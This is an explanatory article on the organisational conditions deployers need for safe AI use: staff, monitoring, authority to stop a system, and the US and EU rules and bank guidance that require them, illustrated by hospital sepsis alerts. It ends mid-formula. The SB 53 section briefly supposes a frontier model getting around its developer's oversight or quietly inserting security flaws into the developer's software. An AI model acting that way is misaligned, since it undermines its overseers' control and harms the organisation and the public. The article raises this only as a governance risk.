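# Minimum organisational conditions for safe AI deployment

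## What a minimum organisational condition is

A minimum organisational condition is something an organisation must have in place for its use of a particular artificial intelligence (AI) system to be acceptable. Examples are staff who can check the system's output, data for detecting drops in its performance, and a person with the authority to switch it off. A deployment's minimum is the full set of these conditions. The subject belongs partly to AI governance and partly to the older study of how organisations run dangerous technology without accidents. It starts from the premise that a system can pass its tests and still do harm where nobody can supervise it.

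### One sepsis alert in several hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a program that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The first version was not very accurate. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients, which found that the program flagged 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

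MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, still got good results with Epic's sepsis model. *Epic's sepsis model used at 100+ hospitals has conflicting results*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that between August and December 2019, researchers randomised emergency patients to usual care, either alone or with the model's alert and a notice to the department's pharmacist. MetroHealth reported that patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner and, on average, spent more days alive and out of hospital. In *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, the principal investigator, Tarabichi, called the model "merely the tool" that brought the team together in time. He may well be right, but the trial tested the alert and the pharmacist notice together, so it can't separate their effects.

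In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the same program after nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and after the pandemic arrived. The share of patients who set one off rose from 9% to 21%, and the daily total rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, but even accurate alerts disrupt care when staff are short. Michigan had nurses who reported the problem and someone who could act on their reports, and a hospital with the same software but neither of these would have left the alerts on.

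The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It beat the old version at all four, but the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's setting. At their own thresholds, staff looking for sepsis within the next four hours would have had to evaluate 69 alerts to find one true case at Michigan and 24 at Emory. If each alert took five minutes (an assumed figure), each case found would require nearly six hours of staff time at Michigan and two at Emory. Silencing repeat alerts, as Wong and colleagues recommend, would reduce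 both times. Whether the alert is acceptable therefore depends on whether the hospital has found its own threshold and can spare the staff time.

### The basic terms

Epic is the *provider* of this system, the organisation that builds or supplies it. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it in its own work. A hospital that built its own sepsis model would be both. *Governance capacity* means the people, skills, authority, information, time and money a deployer has for checking, correcting and stopping its AI systems.

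*Monitoring* means continually collecting evidence on how a deployed system performs, for instance by comparing a sepsis tool's alerts each week with the patients who turned out to have sepsis. *Periodic review* means re-examining at scheduled times whether the system should continue, change or stop. An organisation can easily have one without the other, for example if it has a dashboard but no set date for acting on the results, or holds an annual meeting with no data to examine.

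Both are necessary because of *drift*, a change in a system's performance over time caused by changes in the system, its users or its surroundings. The pandemic changed Michigan's patients within weeks, but slower drift is harder to see. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested it on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it. Ward staff would probably never notice a change of that size unless somebody counted the errors.

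*Repair capacity* is the ability to act on monitoring results by fixing, restricting or withdrawing the system. A hospital can pause Epic's alerts on its own, but it depends on Epic to redesign the model.

### The model, the organisation and the fit between them

An assessor can examine the model, the organisation's general maturity, or the organisation's readiness to deploy a particular system at a particular scale. Evidence about any one of these is weak evidence about the other two.

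The model's measured accuracy depends partly on the hospital where it is tested. Tests usually report a figure such as the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Outside tests of Epic's first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, and the second version ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems.

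General maturity, meaning policies, committees, training and a good record, helps an organisation but does not establish that it can handle a new kind of system. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* (2026), an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, gives the example of a security team that is excellent at protecting networks but has no particular ability to judge whether a medical triage model disadvantages some class of patients. A staff member of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, made a similar distinction in a comment on *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023). An acquaintance had called Lightcone adequate to develop advanced AI because it seemed generally trustworthy. The staff member disagreed because Lightcone's habit of moving fast suited a website and would have to change greatly for work where one failure could be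 catastrophic.

A minimum organisational condition concerns readiness, and the Institutional Alignment Readiness framework is one proposal for judging it. Readiness depends on the scale of the deployment and on the stakes. A hospital with one sepsis pharmacist may be ready to run the sepsis alert in its emergency department but not on every ward. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* describes US guidance to banks on financial models as letting a small institution scale its controls down "but never to zero", although whether small deployers can afford even that remains in dispute.

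### The parts of governance capacity

A deployer needs a named person with authority to stop the system. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* gives several reasons why this is difficult in practice. Projects have inertia, and staff resist a pause when they don't know what they will do during it or fear for their jobs. Whoever owns the process also needs the clear backing of the chief executive. The post is about companies that develop AI, but the same pressures exist in any organisation that has come to rely on a system.

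Someone also has to recognise a wrong output. *Review coverage* is the share of outputs that someone or something checks before they take effect, and the *catch rate* is the share of errors in those outputs that the reviewer finds and corrects. High coverage does little good if reviewers lack the training to disagree with the system.

A deployer needs outcome data to find the cases a system missed, because staff who review alerts cannot see the patients who never triggered one. Wong, Currey and colleagues could measure missed cases because hospital records contain cultures, antibiotic doses and measures of organ function, from which they worked out who had developed sepsis. Missed cases are harder to measure for a benefits office that screens applications for fraud, since it may never learn whether the people it did not investigate had committed fraud.

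Time and continuing funding are easy to leave out of a purchase decision, even though drift continues after the project budget ends. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* lists the resources needed to sustain a system among the main barriers to sepsis AI, and reports a study of 15 US medical centres that found implementation complex and resource-intensive.

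The last part is a route for affected people to complain. A benefits claimant may know that the income figure in the file is wrong when nobody in the office does. At Michigan, nurses filled this role. Patients hardly could, since few would know that a score existed. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) discuss states rather than hospitals, but they also count the power to contest a system, along with the power to inspect and adapt it, as part of the ability to govern. They object that technical standards describe a compliant process without addressing whether institutions can verify compliance in practice.

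### Origins in research on high-reliability organisations

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that could easily have had catastrophes but had not. Karl Weick soon joined them. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts lists the first three organisations as the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant.

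The carriers were the most surprising. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes ships whose crews turn over almost completely every forty months. For each landing, sailors must set four engines that brake the aircraft, and as many as a dozen people may listen in to check the settings. Crews on the USS Enterprise had made about a million such settings with no recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations under the proper circumstances, with no penalty for being wrong. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to crew and equipment rise, and they concluded that operating that safely requires a minimum budget.

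In 1999, Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed research on high-reliability organisations into five traits. These organisations study every failure and near miss, distrust simple explanations, keep a few people closely aware of current operations, practise for surprises, and let whoever has the relevant expertise make decisions.

It is doubtful how far these traits apply to an ordinary deployer. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the researchers chose organisations with good records and then studied their practices, which cannot show that the practices caused the records. The organisations also had stable technology, nearly complete technical knowledge of it, and few goals that competed with safety. A hospital using a proprietary model that its supplier replaced after four years lacks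 at least the first two.

Leveson and colleagues also point out that the sailor's power to halt operations works because an aborted landing on a carrier almost always leads to a safe state. A pilot who aborts at a busy airport may cross the path of another aircraft. An off switch for an AI system likewise needs a safe fallback. A hospital can go back to usual care, but a benefits office that has dismissed its caseworkers may have nothing to go back to. The five traits are better read as possible necessary conditions than as a recipe. Roberts herself finds it disconcerting that "HRO" (high-reliability organisation) has become a marketing label.

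### Dietterich's argument against some deployments

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applied this research to AI. His argument has five steps:

1. Some human organisation deploys every AI system.
2. Powerful technology magnifies the mistakes of its designers and users.
3. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, the people and the AI together must therefore function as a high-reliability organisation.
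4. In some situations the surrounding organisation cannot achieve this.
5. Nobody should deploy the AI system in those situations.

Dietterich's examples come from face recognition. Across 15 deployments at public events, the South Wales Police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of the alarms were false. Dietterich thinks a police force could manage the false alarms if people checked every alarm, looked for patterns in the errors and kept the warrant list clean, though he says he does not know the South Wales force's actual procedures. His second example is face recognition in the body cameras of US police. A single officer facing someone believed to be armed has no time to check whether an alarm is false, and Dietterich finds it hard to imagine an organisational design that would help.

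The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is open to the same doubts as high-reliability research. But the conclusion can rest on weaker assumptions than Dietterich's. If an organisation cannot tell a false alarm from a true one before someone acts on it, and the action may kill, it has reason enough not to deploy AI, whatever explains the record of aircraft carriers. His closing sentence would confine AI to organisations that maintain high reliability, without mentioning risk, but his argument supports that restriction only for high-risk uses.

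### Perrow's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow held that some systems will have accidents however good the organisation running them is. His theory of normal accidents, which he summarised in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, rests on two properties. In an *interactively complex* system, small failures can combine in ways that no designer or operator foresaw. A *tightly coupled* system has no slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, four failures interacted. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but they followed their training and made the accident worse.

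Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled also make contradictory demands on management. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only those at the top can see the whole system, but complexity requires decisions on the spot, because only the operators can work out what is going wrong. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both, and concluded that society should abandon, sharply scale back or redesign some systems with catastrophic potential.

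*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarises the high-reliability theorists' view that an organisation can decentralise its decisions while centralising its culture and goals. Perrow was unconvinced, citing Scott Sagan's study of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system, which found high-reliability theory inadequate. Leveson and colleagues criticise Perrow too. He ranked nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and commercial aircraft crash very rarely. He ranked mining much lower, though it has a long history of deaths. In their view, engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system. For example, air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

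This last point considerably weakens the objection for AI, at least while the system only advises. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, treats hospitals as tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, but a sepsis alert that waits for a nurse's judgement adds some slack. If the hospital connected the alert directly to drug orders, that slack would disappear. A deployer that could not meet the minimum for the automatic version might still meet it for the advisory one. Perrow's objection remains strong where outputs take effect immediately and feed into other systems, and adding reviewers may not help in those cases. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes building high-reliability principles into AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Perrow would presumably ask whether the added safeguards create new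 interactions.

### The kinds of evidence

An ideal test of where the minimum lies would give the same AI system to many organisations, vary their governance capacity at random and measure the harm. Without such a test, the available evidence is partial. Written rules show what authorities require of deployers, though a requirement may be in force for years without making anyone safer. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate how much review a given error rate calls for and how soon a system needs re-examination, but the results depend on the accuracy of the catch rates and rates of drift used as inputs. Experiments can measure catch rates directly, though usually in calmer conditions than those in workplaces such as a hospital ward at night.

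Case reports, like the one from Michigan, show how an organisation's strengths or failings changed the outcome, but not how often this happens, because people write up the striking cases. Surveys and cost studies can estimate how common governance capacity is and what it costs, though organisations tend to describe themselves favourably. Compliance records go further by comparing what deployers report with a fixed list of requirements, but they still cannot establish that a control works. Enforcement records show what happens to deployers that fall short, although an absence of penalties could mean either that everyone complied or that nobody checked.

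## What written rules require of a deploying organisation

Some of the most complete written lists of what a deployer must have in place come from the rules for US federal agencies, the European Union's AI Act and the supervision of US banks, which have run statistical models for decades. The lists overlap considerably and leave most quantities unspecified, such as how many reviewers a system needs or how often someone must re-examine it. Since 2025, US and EU officials have loosened or postponed parts of these requirements.

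### The rule for US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that oversees federal agencies' budgets and management. Its director, Vought (2025), told agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* to adopt AI faster and with less bureaucracy. The memorandum, usually called M-25-21, also sets minimum practices for *high-impact AI*. It does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow the minimum practices.

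A use of AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This applies even if a human makes the final decision. The memo lists fifteen categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient risk assessment, benefit fraud detection and biometric identification by police. A sepsis alert in a veterans' hospital would therefore be presumed high-impact.

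An official can rebut the presumption by recording in writing that the output is not a principal basis for the decision. This looks like the weakest point of the definition, because a caseworker's reliance on a score is hard to observe and may grow as the caseworker gets used to it. A use that was advisory in its first month could therefore become high-impact without any change to the system. The memo requires every agency to have a chief AI officer, who may reopen the question at any time, but someone must first notice that the caseworker's reliance has grown.

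For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the system before deployment and prepare plans to reduce its risks;
2. complete an impact assessment;
3. monitor the system for poor performance and adverse effects;
4. train and assess the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
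7. let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions.

Agencies often buy systems whose code and data they cannot inspect. They must then test these systems from outside, for example by sending queries and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting back the results. With the second method, the agency depends on the vendor to run the test honestly.

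Most of the organisational requirements are in the impact assessment. It compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, describes the data, estimates the effects on privacy and civil rights, and sets a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not take part in development must review it and note any concerns or gaps. These comments go to the official who accepts the risk and signs.

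The signature is valuable because it makes a named person answerable for the decision. But the reviewer cannot block a deployment and only has to be independent of the system's development, so the reviewer could work for the office that wants to use the system. Vought also encourages agencies to let the official responsible for a program's results accept its risks, "at the lowest appropriate level". That official knows the work best but also has the most to gain from going ahead. The memo gives operators no matching authority to stop. On the aircraft carriers that the high-reliability researchers studied, the Navy gave that authority to the lowest-ranked sailors on deck.

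### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

A pilot programme is exempt from the minimum practices if it is of "limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still let people opt in or out when possible, and apply the practices where practicable. The exemption is sensible in principle, because an agency usually has to try a system in its own offices to learn how it behaves there. But the memo sets no limit on the number of people or months, and a pilot that screens real benefit claims can harm real claimants.

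The chief AI officer can also grant a *waiver*, a recorded decision to let a deployment go ahead without one of the required practices. A waiver is permitted if the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or if it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency short of trained reviewers might well invoke the second ground, and would then be excused from a governance requirement because it lacked governance capacity. This is harder to do quietly because the chief AI officer must decide personally, based on a written risk assessment of that particular system, and then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify it again every year and publish a summary.

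If a high-impact use lacks a required practice and has no exemption, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. To do this safely, a benefits office may need caseworkers to take over before it switches the system off. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document the practices. They must also have a plan for discontinuing any high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level, and must stop using it permanently if they cannot properly reduce the risk. These requirements come close to Dietterich's conclusion that an organisation should not deploy what it cannot supervise.

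### What the memo leaves open

The memo is much more exact about paperwork than about supervision. It gives agencies 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and 30 days to report a waiver, but it qualifies six of the seven practices with words such as "periodic", "suitable" or "where feasible". Weekly checks and checks every three years would both count as periodic human review. The memo does not specify how many reviewers an agency needs, how much they must review or what share of errors they must catch. Agencies must assess their operators, which could include planting known errors to see how many they find, but the memo does not require this.

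OMB's previous memo, M-24-10 of March 2024, required a human review of systems at least once a year and after any significant modification. M-25-21 drops the yearly interval for these reviews but keeps it for renewing waivers.

The looser wording is defensible because the same memo covers translation, hazardous chemicals and parole decisions, and no single interval would suit them all. Each agency must also set its own reassessment schedule in the impact assessment. Whether the interval is short enough depends on the internal reviewer and the official who signs. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the pandemic changed the sepsis alert's behaviour within weeks, so a yearly review would have come far too late.

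### The EU's duties on deployers and providers

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies to both companies and public bodies. Its heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems. A system can count as high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or public benefits. It can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component in a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026.

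The amendment did not change the main list of deployers' duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement goes further than anything M-25-21 provides for operators. A nurse who can see that an alert is wrong but has no power to do anything about it would not meet the standard. If a deployer has reason to think, even without proof, that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the public authority that supervises the market.

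The Act otherwise leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, but it sets a minimum number of staff for one task. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, includes a rule on systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers may lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. The exemption could cover Dietterich's example of the officer with a body camera, who has no time to check a match.

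Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool. The assessment must describe how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may harm, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must update the assessment when it decides that something has changed, but there is no fixed date for review. The article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that this duty is a minimum for public bodies and that national authorities may demand closer scrutiny.

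Providers have more duties than deployers. They need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping, resources and the responsibilities of management and staff. They must also run *post-market monitoring*, the systematic collection and analysis of data on how a system performs throughout its life. The table compares the main duties.

| Condition | US agencies under M-25-21 | EU deployers of high-risk systems | EU providers of high-risk systems |
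|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before use | Testing, and an impact assessment with an internal reviewer and a signature | A fundamental rights impact assessment, for some deployers only | Testing before, during and after development, at a frequency the provider sets |
| People | "Sufficient and periodic" training; "suitable" oversight | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Written responsibilities for management and staff; resource management |
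| Monitoring | Testing and periodic human review, where feasible | Monitoring based on the provider's instructions | Systematic collection and analysis of performance data |
| Records | Impact assessment; central list of high-impact uses and waivers | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Automatic logs, for at least six months; technical documents for ten years |
| Stopping | Discontinue a use that lacks a practice and has no exemption | Suspend on reason to think the system presents a risk | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules |
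| Serious incidents | No separate reporting duty | Tell the provider immediately, then the authorities | Report within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the gravest incidents |
| Affected people | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | Notice that the deployer is using the system on them | No direct duty in the articles compared here |

The EU's rules for deployers and providers depend on each other. Deployers monitor a system according to the provider's instructions, and providers analyse data that deployers may supply. Much therefore depends on the quality of the instructions. If a provider instructed hospitals to count a sepsis alert's false alarms but not the cases it missed, the hospitals could follow the instructions faithfully and the provider could analyse all the data it received, but nobody would know how many patients the alert had missed.

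### Frontier developers and systems used only in-house

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, places organisational duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. It became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year, and describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff carry it out. The statute lets each company set its own minimum for those practices and then requires the company to meet it. This suits a field where methods change fast, but it allows a company to set itself an easy standard.

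The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers models that pose "systemic risk", comes closer than most rules do to listing the governance capacity an organisation needs. Signatories commit to assigning people responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking risks, and to giving them enough staff, money, information and computing power, though the code does not specify amounts.

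A frontier developer is also a deployer when it uses its own model, for instance to write software or run research, but fewer rules cover this use. EU duties on general-purpose models mostly depend on a provider placing the model on the market. A recital (an explanatory note at the front of the Act) excludes models that a provider uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes research and development before release. A company could therefore rely heavily on an unsold model without having the duties that selling it would bring. The gap is much narrower for ordinary high-risk systems, because the Act treats a company's first use of its own system as putting that system into service. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool has the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

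SB 53 closes part of the gap. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. But "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that steadily introduced small security flaws into its developer's own software might do a lot of harm without meeting that definition. The public would also be unlikely to notice, since outsiders who might complain about a released product never see an internal one.

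### US bank guidance from 2011 to 2026

Banks use models to score borrowers, value investments and detect money laundering, and a bad model can cause large losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing this risk. According to the San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the guidance applied to every banking organisation that the Federal Reserve supervised, as appropriate to its size and complexity. Banks were to review each model at least once a year to check whether it was working as intended and whether they were validating it well enough. Validation, which tests whether a model is sound and fit for its purpose, is more demanding than this review.

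The difference between review and validation became important in October 2025, when the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025) told community banks that they could choose how often and in what way to validate their models, because the guidance did not require annual validation. This was true of the 2011 text, which asked for a yearly review but left the frequency of full validation more open. *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes the bulletin as correcting misinterpretations, and reports that examiners would no longer criticise a bank solely for how often it validated. On that reading, the bulletin removed work that the guidance had never required. The yearly review remained in place, though a small bank might easily have missed the distinction.

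Six months later, in April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, replaced the 2011 guidance altogether. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's summary, reports that the agencies dropped the annual review, the explicit duties of boards of directors, and much of the detail on validation and monitoring.

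The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will face no supervisory criticism for not complying with it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more guarded, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. An FDIC examiner could presumably still object to a neglected model that was causing losses. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they are significantly exposed to model risk.

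*Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that banks should still generally validate a model before first using it, unless the business need is urgent and other controls compensate. They should also have the models they buy validated, and monitor them afterwards. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* makes each bank responsible for choosing its own practices, and the advice, though reasonable, is no longer a minimum requirement.

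The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and AI agents (agentic AI), because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks therefore have official advice on familiar statistical models but very little on the systems they know least. The agencies still expect a bank's existing governance to guide its controls on the excluded tools. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out agentic AI for themselves. The agencies planned a request for information to gather comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Any new guidance would have to come after that.

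### The EU's postponement

The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. A week before the deadline, the amending regulation came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, a delay of 16 months, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The postponed duties include Article 26 and the fundamental rights impact assessment, so deployers as well as providers have more time to comply.

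The European Union said it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance were late, and the national authorities that would supervise providers had not been set up on time. The legislators argued that applying the duties on the original date would have raised costs by more than the benefit of keeping that date.

This is a good reason to delay the providers' duties. An engineer who must demonstrate an "appropriate level of accuracy" needs an agreed way to measure it. It is a weaker reason to delay the deployers' duties, because a hospital doesn't need a European standard to name the person who can suspend its sepsis alert, or to keep six months of logs. The best argument for delaying both is that deployers must monitor systems according to the provider's instructions, and providers will write those instructions under duties that are also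 delayed. Even so, Parliament and the Council could have kept the duties of competent oversight and suspension on the original timetable. Deployers can still meet those duties voluntarily during the delay.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, and the exemption extends to deployers. The exemption ends only if the design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring model from 2026 could therefore drift, becoming steadily less accurate as applicants and jobs change, and stay exempt because nobody had redesigned it. If a deployer updated the model to fix this, the full rules might apply, so the deployer has a small incentive to leave the model unchanged.

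The amendment softened some duties as well as delaying them. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. They must take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems must still assign oversight to competent people, so the change matters most for systems that are not high-risk. More small companies can now use a simplified quality management system. The Commission will no longer impose a binding template for post-market monitoring plans. It has until September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, three months before the first providers need it.

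### Whose capacity was short

A shortage of capacity lay behind most of these changes, but different organisations were short of it.

- **Community banks, 2025.** The deployers lacked staff and money. A bank with a handful of analysts can't easily spare them to validate every model each year.
- **Bank guidance, 2026.** The $30 billion line again relieves smaller deployers. The exclusion of generative and agentic AI looks more like a shortage on the regulators' side, since they were not ready to advise on systems that were changing so quickly. Neither explains why the guidance became unenforceable for the largest banks, which can afford to review their models. The agencies cited supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling.
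- **EU high-risk duties, 2026.** The standards bodies and national authorities were late. Deployers' own readiness hardly figures in the stated reasons. The legislators also wrote in a demand for adequate resources for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, which suggests that they worried about its capacity too.
- **EU literacy duty, 2026.** Smaller companies found the duty burdensome, according to the legislators, who also thought that a strict requirement would not suit every kind of provider and deployer.

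M-25-21 is a less clear example, because OMB presented the memo's changes as removing bureaucracy and did not say that agencies had been unable to carry out yearly reviews.

The remedy depends on who fell short. If a standard is late, the duty can start once it arrives. Delay does not help a small bank, however, because it will still be small in 2028. Regulators must either provide help, lower the requirement or accept that the bank should not use the model.

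### The argument over proportionality

The case for proportionality starts with the fact that some compliance work takes as long for a small deployer as for a large one. If, for example, a proper review of a lending model takes 100 hours however many loans the bank makes, a bank that makes 500 loans a year spends 12 minutes of review on each, while a bank that makes 500,000 spends less than a second. A uniform rule could push small deployers to stop using AI altogether, even where a simple model would treat borrowers more consistently than a tired loan officer. It could also produce poor reviews, because a deployer that must file a validation report every year but has nobody qualified to write one will probably file a bad one. Reviewing low-stakes models also leaves staff less time to review dangerous ones.

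However, a deployer's small size does not reduce the harm to each person affected, such as an applicant whom a faulty model wrongly refuses. Small deployers are also less likely to have the data and specialists to notice that something is wrong, so a size threshold tends to exempt the organisations that most need the check. If 200 community banks buy the same scoring model and each leaves the checking to somebody else, a single error could affect as many people as an error at a very large bank.

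Much of the disagreement is about what size is supposed to measure. Bank supervisors worry in large part about how far a bank's failure would threaten the financial system, and its assets are a sensible guide to that, but they are a poor guide to how much a refused loan matters to the applicant. M-25-21 avoids this mistake by tying its practices to the effect of a decision, whatever the size of the agency. The EU's amended rule on quality management lets providers scale their procedures to their size, but they must "in any event" keep the rigour and protection that compliance requires. A small provider of a simple system could probably do both. For a small provider of a complicated system, scaling down may conflict with keeping that rigour and protection, which should then take priority.

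On balance, there seems to be a strong case for scaling the method of review but a weak one for scaling the level of protection. Small deployers can share the cost of review. The 2026 bank guidance already allows outside parties to validate a bought model, so 200 banks could jointly pay for one good validation, though each would still have to check the model on its own customers. A deployer can also limit the deployment instead of reducing the checks. For example, a hospital with one sepsis pharmacist could run an alert only in the department where that pharmacist works. In the changes to the bank guidance and the AI Act, officials mostly adjusted the requirement to fit the available capacity. The duty to discontinue in M-25-21 instead keeps the requirement and stops the deployment.

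### How much a rule can prove

Written rules are good evidence of what officials thought necessary and feasible at the time. Bank supervisors, OMB and EU legislators had quite different aims, but all arrived at testing, monitoring and some form of assigned responsibility. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it isn't strong confirmation, because people who write such rules read each other's work and may repeat each other's mistakes.

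The rules are much weaker evidence of what is sufficient. OMB required yearly human review in 2024 and dropped the interval in 2025, and the bank regulators kept theirs for 15 years before deleting it, although systems did not become slower to drift in the meantime. Neither M-25-21 nor the EU's amending regulation reports any measurement of how many errors reviewers catch or how quickly a system's performance declines. A deployer could satisfy every clause and still have too few people. For example, neither text would help a hospital work out how many nurses it needs to check its sepsis alerts.

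## How much review a deployment needs: models of review capacity

A deployer can estimate how many reviewers it needs from a few numbers: how often the system is right, how good the final decisions have to be, what share of errors a reviewer catches, and how long a review takes. The arithmetic is simple, but reliable values are much harder to get, and a modest change in one of them can make a workable deployment impossible.

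### The minimum coverage

Suppose a system is right with probability s. Reviewers check a share r of its outputs, picked at random, and correct a share c of the errors among them, so r is the review coverage and c is the catch rate. The system gets a share 1 − s of its outputs wrong, and review removes r × c of those errors. This gives

delivered quality = s + r × c × (1 − s)

For delivered quality to reach a target p, the coverage must satisfy

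r ≥ (p − s) / ((1 − s) × c)

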